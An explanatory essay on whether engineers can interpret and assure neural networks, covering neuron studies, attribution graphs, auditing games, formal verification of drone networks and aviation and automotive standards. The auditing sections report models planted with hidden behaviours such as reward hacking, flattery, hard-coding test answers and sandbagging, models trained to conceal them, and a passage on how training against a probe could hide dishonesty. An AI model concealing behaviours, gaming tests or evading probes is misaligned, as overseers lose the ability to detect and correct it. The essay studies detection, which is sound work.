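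A description of what activates a neuron can also miss the neuron's effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron that makes the word "John" more likely in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. When they examined neurons' effects, they found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. The model usually used many neurons to recall a fact, but most of them represented something related to that fact.

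Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, much as autoencoder features had, but they steered a model about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and provided evidence that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared to hide it instead. The last two results are more relevant to a company looking for unforeseen hazards, because it has no labelled examples of those hazards to train a classifier on.

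### Smaller shares, larger numbers

Goodfire's measurement of how few neurons matter came from a single model, so a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated it on 23. They allowed prediction error to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In all four families of ordinary models, without experts, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold:

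| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

They also rechecked Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched because it handles every token. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under their method from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. This weakens the headline figure but not the main finding, because the model can still do without most of its activations.

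The study didn't test whether people can understand the neurons that remain, and inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% claim separately. But its results show that a falling percentage can be misleading. Someone explaining a single prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model would still have to deal with 286,000 neurons, even though they are a smaller share of the total.

Superposition may still occur in the residual stream, even if it doesn't occur in the neurons. The residual stream is a running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds its output to. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 numbers at each token, and about 459,000 neurons write to it, or 112 for every number. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in the stream, where compression is most needed, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much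 noise. If she is right, researchers can name neurons directly but may still need something like an autoencoder to interpret the information passed between layers.

To settle what the parts are, researchers could give raters a mixture of neurons, autoencoder features and random directions from the same model, without telling them which was which. The raters would describe each part, then use the description to predict its activations on new text, including near misses such as Utah for a Colorado neuron. They would also predict how switching the part off would change the output. If neurons did about as well as the best alternative at every strength of activation, Cammarata would be right to study neurons. If autoencoder features did much better, and the reconstruction lost little of the model's performance, the case for autoencoders would be strong. If neurons did well only at high activations,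 the dispute would remain open, because weak activations can matter in combination.

### Following one answer through a model

Even if researchers agree on the parts, they still have to find out how much of a model's behaviour those parts explain. The best-known attempt uses attribution graphs, which show how parts of a model contributed to one output on one prompt.

Anthropic's researchers studied how a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They replaced the model's neurons with features from a transcoder, which is similar to an autoencoder but predicts a block's output from its input. They also held the model's attention fixed as it was on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, so researchers can trace each contribution back. "Error nodes" correct for the transcoder's mistakes so that the totals match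 the real model's, but these nodes can't be interpreted. Finally, the researchers dropped the weak connections, named the features and checked the result by changing some of them. For instance, replacing "Texas" with "California" should change the answer to "Sacramento".

Suppose "Austin" gets a score of 10, of which 5 points come from a feature for Texas, 3 from a feature for naming a capital and 2 from an error node. If 80% of the Texas feature's activation comes from "Dallas" and the rest from error, the path from Dallas through Texas explains 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the score. Error already accounts for 30%, which is the error node's 2 points plus 1 of the Texas feature's 5. The other 30% comes from the feature for naming a capital, which has not yet been traced.

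In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that these graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that even the successful examples captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure is useful because papers usually show only successes, but it doesn't measure coverage, since the researchers chose the prompts and decided for themselves what was satisfying. A random sample of what people ask a chatbot, including long documents and computer code, would probably give a lower figure.

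Arora and colleagues repeated the work on cities and capitals using the neurons of a small Llama model. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons. Using neurons directly removes the transcoder's errors, so more of the path should be traceable, though the path is no shorter.

### Correct labels and wrong predictions

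An engineer could correctly label both neurons in the small braking network from the beginning and still be unable to predict from the labels whether the car will brake. At 20 metres per second, the first neuron is active when the gap is below about 40.5 metres, and the second when it is above about 39.0, so she could fairly label them "short gap" and "long gap". At a gap of 39.9 metres, both are active, and whether the car brakes depends on how strongly each one responds and how much weight the output gives it. In this case the second neuron outweighs the first, and the car doesn't brake.

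Longer chains make the problem worse. Suppose a model reaches an answer in ten steps, and an engineer has a description of each step that is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, her account of the whole chain is right

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

or 60% of the time. With 100 steps, it would be right about 0.6% of the time. To be right about all ten steps 95% of the time, she would need descriptions that were each about 99.5% accurate.

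For real networks, the whole account may be more accurate than this calculation suggests. Some errors cancel or don't affect the answer, and if all ten descriptions fail on the same unusual inputs, the account could still be right 95% of the time. Engineers would need to test the descriptions together before relying on either possibility. Strong interactions could also make the account less accurate than the calculation suggests, as was found in attempts to prove guarantees for the children's-story model.

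This largely explains why Cammarata says 90% and Hilton says less than 0.01%. Cammarata counts the neurons whose main job someone can name, while Hilton is talking about how much people understand of everything that happens inside a model. If 3% of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model were unexplained, that would be about 8,600 of the 286,000 it uses for each token. Those 286,000 neurons also form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs probably don't interact in any important way, but researchers would have to find the ones that do. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unknown how much combinations of neurons matter.

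Other measurements of coverage are also low, even in networks made easier to read. For example, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured 15% for OpenAI's sparse model, although their test was stricter than asking whether a neuron has one main job.

Researchers could settle the question of coverage by testing all the descriptions at once. For each token, they would replace every neuron's activation with the value its description predicts, then measure how well the model still performs. Nanda and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with the formulas for their addition network. For a large language model, researchers would probably have to start with one layer and then add others, because predicting hundreds of thousands of activations for each token takes a lot of computation. They could measure the damage as Bushnaq suggests, by estimating how much less computing power it would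 take to train a model that performs equally badly. If the model kept nearly all its ability, the descriptions would cover most of what it does, including how the parts work together. If it performed badly even though each description had passed its own test, the descriptions would be missing fine details or interactions between the parts.

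## Can engineers' skills and tools mature in time?

A description that passed all of those tests would still be of little use to an engineer who misread it. Most engineers have years of practice with source code but very little with explanations of networks, and researchers keep changing the tools that produce those explanations. Both problems could ease with time, but AI models are improving too, so it matters how quickly people and tools can catch up.

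### Four out of eleven questioned the jump

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted faults in a set of US census data and asked 11 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company to examine a model trained on it to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model and could look at its curves. The other five had a more opaque model of about the same accuracy and SHAP, the program that estimates Shapley values.

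One fault imitated a careless way of filling in missing values. The researchers changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average for the whole data set, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the jump. "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense," one said. Only one noticed that the data used three different names for federal employees. Ten realised that a model trained on figures from 1994 might not work today, but they didn't need a chart to see that. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems and rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

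The team then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they didn't rate it any less ready for use. About two-thirds of all respondents thought the model was more ready than not. When the researchers asked what the scores on a chart of a single prediction meant, 5.6% answered accurately and 54.6% showed no understanding.

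Experience helped a little. People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was only −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence. One participant with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the rearranged charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the jump in age. People using the additive model also read its charts more accurately than people using SHAP, which supports Rudin's preference for models that need no separate explanation.

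The survey was harder than real work in one respect, because participants could only look at charts. An engineer at work could run more tests, but would only do so if she already suspected a problem.

A short course may not be enough to fix this. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, studied 194 graduate students from a course where 63% had some experience as data scientists. After 160 minutes of lectures, two readings and a lab session on explanation methods, the students spent about eight hours explaining a device that screens diabetics for eye disease. Their explanations were meant mainly for nurses and patients.

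Nearly all the students could run the tools. In the first experiment, 98% of the explanations for individual results highlighted parts of the photograph of the eye. But the researchers judged that about 88% of the explanations would make sense only to someone with machine-learning expertise. One student printed the Shapley values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers, and another attributed a diagnosis to "image_embedding_973". In a second experiment, students' grades depended on whether they followed a written policy on explanations. They followed it more closely, but their explanations were hardly any easier to understand.

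An engineer can follow things that a patient can't, so some of these explanations might have worked for colleagues. Everyone also had the same lessons, so the experiment can't show whether the lessons helped. Sankaranarayanan's study of novice programmers is more encouraging. Those who had to explain generated code before using it failed at maintaining it about half as often as those who didn't. Teachers could try something similar with networks by giving an engineer explanations, having her predict the model's output on new inputs, and then showing her the real outputs. She would soon see which explanations she had misread, and an examiner could mark her predictions.

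### Learning chess from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn things from a network that nobody knew before. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), researchers extracted concepts from its network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

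The researchers started from positions where AlphaZero had considered several lines of play and chosen one. For each position, they looked for a direction in a layer's activations that scored the chosen line higher than the rejected ones and used as few neurons as possible. Suppose three neurons have values of 2, 1 and 0 in the chosen line and 1, 1 and 3 in a rejected one. A direction that uses only the first neuron scores the chosen line 2 and the rejected line 1. The researchers then used each direction to find other positions that illustrated the same idea.

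The researchers kept about 17 in every 1,000 candidate concepts. They ruled out 97.6% because they could not teach them to an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in the relevant positions. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not describe those concepts consistently better than human games did.

Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts:

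| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players chose AlphaZero's move in 25% of the puzzles before the lessons and 47% after. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The researchers found the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, statistically significant. A cruder test, which counts only the rises and falls, gives weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about one time in nine even if the lessons had no effect. No comparison group solved the puzzles without the lesson, so the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

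The grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students often do. The method doesn't produce written descriptions of concepts, and the researchers warn that the descriptions they wrote themselves may be incomplete. A chess player can manage without a written description, but a safety engineer has to explain what she has learned in words a colleague can check.

There is some evidence that strong networks move away from concepts people already have. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for ideas such as control of the centre in a chess network with 270 million weights. They could detect these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that make the network play well. People may still be able to understand the deeper layers, since the AlphaZero concepts also came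 from late layers and at least some grandmasters seem to have learned them. But engineers may have to learn new concepts from each network before they can understand it, which takes longer than recognising familiar ones.

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, think engineers can learn from networks in much the same way. They describe researchers who used feature attribution to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow, then used those structures to guide the training of a network that controls the flow. The resulting control strategy was very effective. They also warn that some explanations are illusory, and want researchers to test them for faithfulness and stability. A safety engineer may not discover that an explanation was wrong until there is an accident, whereas a designer trying to reduce drag can measure the drag and discard an explanation that doesn't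 help.

### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers also use auditing games to test whether investigators can find what a model conceals. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game, three of four teams found a language model's secret objective of reward hacking. This was a success, but four teams are too few to establish an error rate, because three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%.

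People can't play the same game twice because they already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) used AI agents as players instead. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internals won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. In one run, an agent guessed from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then checked and confirmed it. The researchers found that tools for examining the internals and searching the training data were both key to winning. They had developed the agents on this same game, so the agents might do worse on a new one.

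AuditBench provides many more games. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of one language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could make ten guesses per run. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only conversation. The most useful additional tool used a second model to write many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without anyone looking inside the model.

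Tools that read or change activations did less well. On average, the five they tested changed the agent's success rate like this, compared with conversation alone:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Weaker training in secrecy | Stronger training in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | 6.7 points better | 3.5 points worse |
| Conversations demonstrating it | Less than 1 point of difference | 3.8 points worse |

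An extra tool can hurt an investigation by distracting the investigator. When the agent steered models towards honesty, they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. In other runs, the tool produced the right evidence but the agent failed to understand it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The practitioner who saw the jump at 38 and said it made sense also failed to understand the evidence.

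Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a better investigator might find more with the same tools. The planted behaviours could also be easier to find than accidental flaws, because training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves clear traces in its activations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes another game, in which auditors tried to spot models that were hiding their abilities and lost outright.

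### What static analysis went through

Before safety engineers rely on explanations, they will want an agreed test of faithfulness, so that two teams judge the same explanation alike. They will also need to know how often a method misses problems and raises false alarms. Somebody has to qualify the tools, by showing that they work well enough for a stated use, and train and examine the people who use them. Independent teams should then be able to repeat the results.

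Static analysis, which checks code without running it, has already gone through much of this process. In the emergency brake example, the doubled speed could be too large for its eight bits. If the stored speed can be anything from 0 to 132, an analyser covers every speed at once by calculating that the doubled value can be anything from 0 to 264. That is over the limit of 255, so it warns of an error. If the designers limit the stored speed to 127, the highest result is 254 and the warning disappears.

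It can also raise false alarms. Suppose a later line subtracts the speed from twice the speed. The result can never be negative, but a simple analyser tracks only the range of each number. It subtracts a number between 0 and 127 from a number between 0 and 254, and warns that the result could be as low as −127. But a correctly built analyser never passes code that contains an error of the kind it checks for, so engineers can trust it when it reports nothing.

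The French computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot published abstract interpretation, the theory behind such analysers, in 1977. In 2003, a tool called Astrée used it to prove that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, about 132,000 lines of code, was free of a whole class of errors. In 2011, the aviation standard gained a supplement on mathematical methods of this kind and a companion document on qualifying tools. Regulators recognised both for use in certification in 2013, 36 years after the theory was published.

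If we date the study of circuits from 2020, the same schedule would end in 2056. This is probably much too pessimistic, because interpretability has more money, faster computers and AI agents to do much of the work. But static analysis started with the advantage that programming languages define what counts as an overflow, whereas researchers still disagree about what the parts of a network are.

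Explanation tools have no guarantee like Astrée's, apart from the proofs people have written for tiny networks, so engineers would have to measure how often the tools miss something. To show with 95% confidence that an auditing method misses fewer than 1% of hidden behaviours, it would have to find about 300 in a row. A perfect score on AuditBench's 56 models would rule out only miss rates above about 5%. Those models share 14 behaviours, so they are not 56 separate tests. Counted as 14 tests, a perfect score would rule out only miss rates above about 19%. Researchers could build a larger set of tests fairly quickly, since this mainly needs computing power, unlike most of the other requirements. They would still have to argue that the planted flaws resemble real ones.

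Researchers have begun to check each other's results independently, as they should. inneratom-ai checked Goodfire's neuron counts, and others re-examined the Clock and Pizza networks, though that re-examination came more than two years after the original study. Tools are also harder to qualify while they keep changing. For example, Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens and an improved version in the same year, and an engineer who had qualified the first would have had to start again to use the second.

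### Explanations that nobody has followed

AI agents could shorten the schedule by running experiments in bulk. Cammarata's colleagues spent months on ten neurons in 2020. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and had it work through six circuits, with 143 parts in all, that people had already explained. For one circuit, the model's task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

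The agent was given the parts involved and had to find out what each one did. It looked at the results so far, wrote down three to five hypotheses, chose new experiments and repeated the process until it settled on a description. This took about 14 tool calls per part. Another model, GPT-5, then tried to match the agent's descriptions with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system that interpreted a fixed set of results in one pass, with about the same success.

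Haklay and colleagues then found that the published answers were not always right. One paper had described a part of a small model as attending to the previous token. When they tested this part on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the paper. An agent could also gain marks without doing any research. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task, and could guess others from superficial clues.

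Haklay and colleagues propose checking explanations without a human answer, by testing whether parts that supposedly do the same job can replace each other. This works at any scale and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But two parts could be perfectly interchangeable and both be mislabeled. Haklay and colleagues also accept that the method doesn't solve all the problems they found.

People could check a sample instead. Suppose agents describe each of the 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and an engineer examines 300 descriptions chosen at random. If she finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, which still allows for almost 4,600 wrong descriptions. That confidence also depends on her recognising mistakes, which most of Kaur and colleagues' participants did not do.

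A machine-checked proof is the only kind of explanation that people could safely use without understanding it. For other explanations, the best available check, which DeepMind's team recommends, is to predict the effect of a change and then make it. A second team should choose the changes, since an agent could otherwise pick ones that suit its explanation. An engineer can use this check to judge how far to rely on the predictions, but it doesn't give her the understanding she would need to notice that everyone had been testing the wrong thing.

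### Ten times a year

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it estimated that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. In a year, that comes to

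2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10,

or a tenfold increase. If engineers took 18 months to qualify an explanation tool, time horizons would have doubled five times and be 32 times longer by the time they finished.

A model that can do ten times as much is not necessarily ten times as hard to explain. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model has 100 times as many weights as the smallest but needs only about 20 times as many neurons per token. Interpretability experiments are also software tasks, so the agents that run them should improve at roughly the same rate. But METR's longest time horizons, 27 hours for public models, are for tasks with checkable answers. An agreed test of faithfulness is therefore more urgent than any particular tool. Large numbers of agents could then work towards meeting it, and engineers could see whether they were succeeding.

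Such a test would create a new risk, however, if developers trained their models to do well on it. If the three-neuron probe's 82% were the probability that an answer was dishonest, training that penalised high scores could make the model honest. It could instead raise the second activation, which has a weight of −1, from 0.5 to 3.5. That would lower the score from 1.5 to −1.5 and the probability to 18%. If later layers ignored the second neuron, the model would behave exactly as before. Both changes would satisfy the penalty equally well, and an engineer couldn't tell from the probe which one had happened.

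AuditBench gives weak evidence that this could happen indirectly. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models only against admitting their behaviours in words. Yet when that training was stronger, tools that read or change activations went from helping the agent modestly to hindering it slightly on the models trained with documents. We don't know why, and the cause may be more in how the agent used the tools than in the activations themselves.

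Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some tools out of training, as teachers keep exam questions secret. They would have to be strict about it, because a company that trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest probe score has also selected for whatever made the score low.

Commercial interest could make the tools improve faster than safety budgets alone would allow. Goedecke points out that AI companies also study their models' internals to make them more capable. Anthropic's researchers once amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought the bridge into every conversation. Goedecke imagines amplifying features for an excellent programmer in the same way. This is a good reason to expect investment, but when developers use a tool to improve a model this way, the tool becomes a less trustworthy source of independent evidence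 about that model.

Much of the remaining work is routine, which is the best reason for optimism. Researchers can plant more flaws, count how many are missed, score engineers' predictions and pay other teams to repeat the results, with agents doing most of the experiments. The best reason for doubt is that investigators have so far done worst on the models most strongly trained to keep secrets, and a more capable model may learn to conceal things without anyone training it to. Engineers could calibrate their tools on thousands of planted flaws and still not know how often they miss concealment that a model learned on its own.

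Engineers also have more time when the system they are assuring changes less often. A hospital can keep the same ventilator model for years, and a carmaker can freeze a pedestrian detector while engineers learn to interpret it, using tools developed elsewhere in the meantime. A company that replaces its language model every few months may finish qualifying a tool on a model that its customers no longer use.

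## How much understanding does safety assurance require?

Engineers who don't have time to learn to interpret a network may still be able to prove some of its properties. In 2017, researchers proved properties of a set of small aviation networks without explaining how the networks produced their outputs.

### Networks that tell a drone when to turn

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. When another aircraft comes near, it advises the drone to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or reports that the drone is clear of conflict. The original design was a huge table of scores, one for each piece of advice in each situation. Its developers wrote down how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be, and a program used this information to calculate the scores. A situation consisted of seven values, including the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and both aircraft's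 speeds.

The table took up more than two gigabytes, too much for the computers that drones carry. The developers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it. Together, the networks needed less than three megabytes. The table's numbers came from a stated calculation that engineers could check, but the networks only approximate those numbers and might do so badly between the table's entries. Distance and speed vary continuously, so nobody could test every value.

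In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) wrote down ten properties the networks should have and built a program to check them. One property is that the network must not answer "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. They proved this for all 42 networks they checked it on. For another property, the program found a situation in which a network violated it. In a few cases the program ran out of time.

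The plain wording of the head-on property is broader than what was proved. The proof covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other aircraft at 960 or more. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second. The proof is correct for every combination in that range, but it doesn't cover a head-on approach from three miles away, where the advice would be more useful. A safety case that includes such a proof should give these numerical limits along with the plain wording.

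### A proof by looking for a counterexample

The program searches for an input that breaks the property. If none exists, the property is proved. The trained braking network is small enough for an engineer to do this search by hand. Suppose she wants to prove that the car brakes whenever the gap is at most 1.8 seconds, so g ≤ 1.8v, at speeds from 10 to 30 metres per second. She looks for a case in that range where the output is zero or less.

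The first neuron receives 0.74v − 0.36g − 0.21, which is smallest when the gap is largest. With g = 1.8v, it comes to

0.74v − 0.648v − 0.21 = 0.092v − 0.21.

This is 0.71 at 10 metres per second and rises with speed, so the first neuron is always on. The second neuron receives −2.62v + 1.33g + 0.48, which is largest when the gap is largest:

−2.62v + 2.394v + 0.48 = −0.226v + 0.48.

This is −1.78 at 10 metres per second and falls as speed increases, so the second neuron is always off. The output therefore equals 2.70 times the first neuron's value and is at least 1.9. The car brakes in all of the infinitely many cases, and the engineer can show this without knowing what either neuron represents.

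If she asks for the full two seconds, this shortcut fails, because each neuron is on in some cases and off in others. She has to check each of the four on-off patterns separately, but each involves only linear inequalities, which standard methods can solve. With both neurons on, she finds the failure from earlier, at 20 metres per second and a gap of 39.9 metres.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on the approach. The 2017 program first solves the weighted sums without enforcing the rule that connects each neuron's input to its output. It then repairs the values that break the rule, and splits a neuron into on and off cases only if it has to. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), the program can often ignore many of the neurons'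 on-off rules altogether. Katz and colleagues could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

Gross and colleagues used an explanation to shorten their proofs about the networks that pick the largest number. The drone proof uses computing power instead. The engineer still has to trust the program, which Katz and colleagues sped up with floating-point arithmetic. This arithmetic rounds its results, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic might fail on the drone's computer. She also has to trust the drone's sensors, because the proof starts from the distance they measure.

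### Stating a property about a pedestrian

Later programs have checked image networks with more than 100 million weights, though usually for very small changes to a single picture. Researchers are still adapting the 2017 method to other designs. *Conv-Reluplex* (November 2026) extends it to convolutional networks, the kind used in the ventilator study. Large language models remain much harder to check because they are far bigger and their attention steps multiply activations together, so their computation doesn't divide neatly into linear cases.

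Better solvers wouldn't help with properties that nobody can write down. The head-on property is easy to write because the network receives distance and direction as numbers. A pedestrian detector receives pixels, and nobody can write the corresponding inequality for those. If someone could, the car could use that inequality instead of the network.

Researchers usually prove something weaker, that no small change to the pixels of a photograph a person has labelled alters the network's answer. For a picture of three million numbers, each of which can change by up to 2 in either direction on a scale of 0 to 255, such a proof covers 5 to the power of three million pictures. But if the pedestrian takes half a step to the left, the pixels along her outline may change by 100 or more, which puts the new picture outside the proof. *DeepSafe* improves on this by grouping labelled examples into clusters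 and checking that the network gives one answer throughout the region around each cluster. It still depends on having labelled examples nearby, and a picture of a woman in a wheelchair pushing a pram could be far from all of them.

These proofs are useful against one hazard, that a little noise or dirt on the lens changes the network's answer. They don't help show that the network finds pedestrians in general. For that, engineers still rely on test photographs, and testing has the limits that led Bloomfield and Rushby to prefer guards.

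### What regulators and standards ask for

None of the main safety rules for learned software requires a readable account of the network, although the aviation standard requires one for code at its higher levels.

The most detailed treatment is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance, which introduces "learning assurance", meaning planned checks on the data, the training and the trained model. These checks take over much of the role of traceability to code. The guidance treats explainability separately and divides it by audience. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need to know how the system behaves and why it failed. Pilots and air traffic controllers need a shorter explanation of the output in front of them, given at the right moment. An applicant must identify what each audience needs and choose methods to provide it.

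The guidance also covers cases where this doesn't succeed. Once the other work is done, the applicant has to assess whether learning assurance and explainability have covered enough of the risk. If not, the applicant has to add separate protection, such as a monitor or a conventional backup, which can compensate for a missing explanation under the guidance.

In late 2025 EASA began turning this approach into regulation with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI to match the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Explainability is one element of the framework, alongside technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes the notice as the first of two steps, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to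 apply the general framework to each area of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, quotes EASA as saying that it would classify AI systems by their level of authority and use safety impact as a second criterion. Classifying systems by authority is sensible because a system that only highlights other aircraft on a screen leaves the pilot a chance to notice its mistakes.

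Three other documents come from standards bodies. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in America and Europe, have been jointly developing one of them, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It focuses on models that finish training before they enter service. The manufacturer has to show the certifier how requirements led to the data, how the data led to the model, and how the code on the aircraft implements that model. An engineer can then trace almost every step, but not how training turned the data into the model's weights.

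For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that the learned component meets its safety requirements. A team can consider explainability, among other properties, when deriving those requirements, so how much a carmaker has to explain might vary greatly from one network to another.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, also from 2024, covers safety functions in any industry. As a technical report, it gives advice and imposes no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards. Those standards aren't sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify other methods that give the component the properties it needs. They can't identify any such methods for Class III. The report also sorts uses of AI, from AI that makes decisions inside a safety function to AI that is kept so separate that it can't affect one.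 The intended successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements.

These examples illustrate the classes, although people could reasonably sort them differently. An additive model that applies an emergency brake might belong in Class I, because an engineer can read all its curves. An ACAS Xu network would fit Class II, since proofs make up for its unreadable weights. A pedestrian detector falls somewhere between Class II and Class III, depending on how much an assessor thinks test photographs can establish. A general language model making safety decisions looks like Class III.

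| Document | Who has to be given an explanation, and of what | What can make up for a poor explanation of the network |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance | Developers, certifiers and investigators, on how the system behaves; pilots and controllers, on the current output | A separate layer of protection |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | The certifier, on how the manufacturer produced and checked the model | Evidence about data and process, and tests against the requirements |
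| ISO/PAS 8800 | Whoever assesses the carmaker's argument, on why the remaining risk is acceptable | Tests, the design of the surrounding system, and monitoring on the road |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Whoever reviews the safety function, on how the technology gets the properties it needs | Other methods for Class II; keeping Class III out of the safety function |

All four leave engineers to judge how much of this is enough. The conventional aviation standard also relies partly on judgement. Holloway and Graydon found that for many of its objectives, nobody had documented why meeting them was enough. But decades of safe flying support the judgements behind that standard, and learned components have no such record yet.

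### Asking the approver to explain

In all of these schemes, a person eventually signs something she may not have understood. Bloomfield's answer starts by generalising a principle of British nuclear regulation: whoever decides to accept a risk should understand it well enough to make a valid decision and take responsibility for it.

Bloomfield proposed two documents in April 2026. The Understanding Basis is a structured argument that the available understanding is enough for a particular decision. It sets out the evidence, the simplifications, the remaining doubts and what would change the conclusion. In the Personal Understanding Statement, a participant in the decision writes down what she herself understands, why she thinks that is enough, and anything that makes her uneasy. Colleagues can then challenge her on it.

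For the drone in its geofence, the Basis could record that nobody understands the network that flies it, but that the decision doesn't depend on the network because a conventional system takes control 50 metres from the boundary. The person approving the drone would have to understand that conventional system thoroughly. In her own statement, she might write that the 50-metre distance is based on a drone flying at 20 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, and that she would withdraw her approval if a heavier battery made it brake more slowly.

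Bloomfield takes his idea of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. For Elgin, someone who understands a subject can use what they know to reason and act, not just repeat it. Their account of the subject doesn't have to be literally true, provided it is "true enough" for the purpose. Engineers often use such accounts. "It brakes when it is less than two seconds behind" is slightly false for the trained braking network, but it is good enough for someone who knows about the 23 centimetres and has decided that they don't matter. An explanation of a large network could be useful in the same way, if anyone could say where it is false and by how much.

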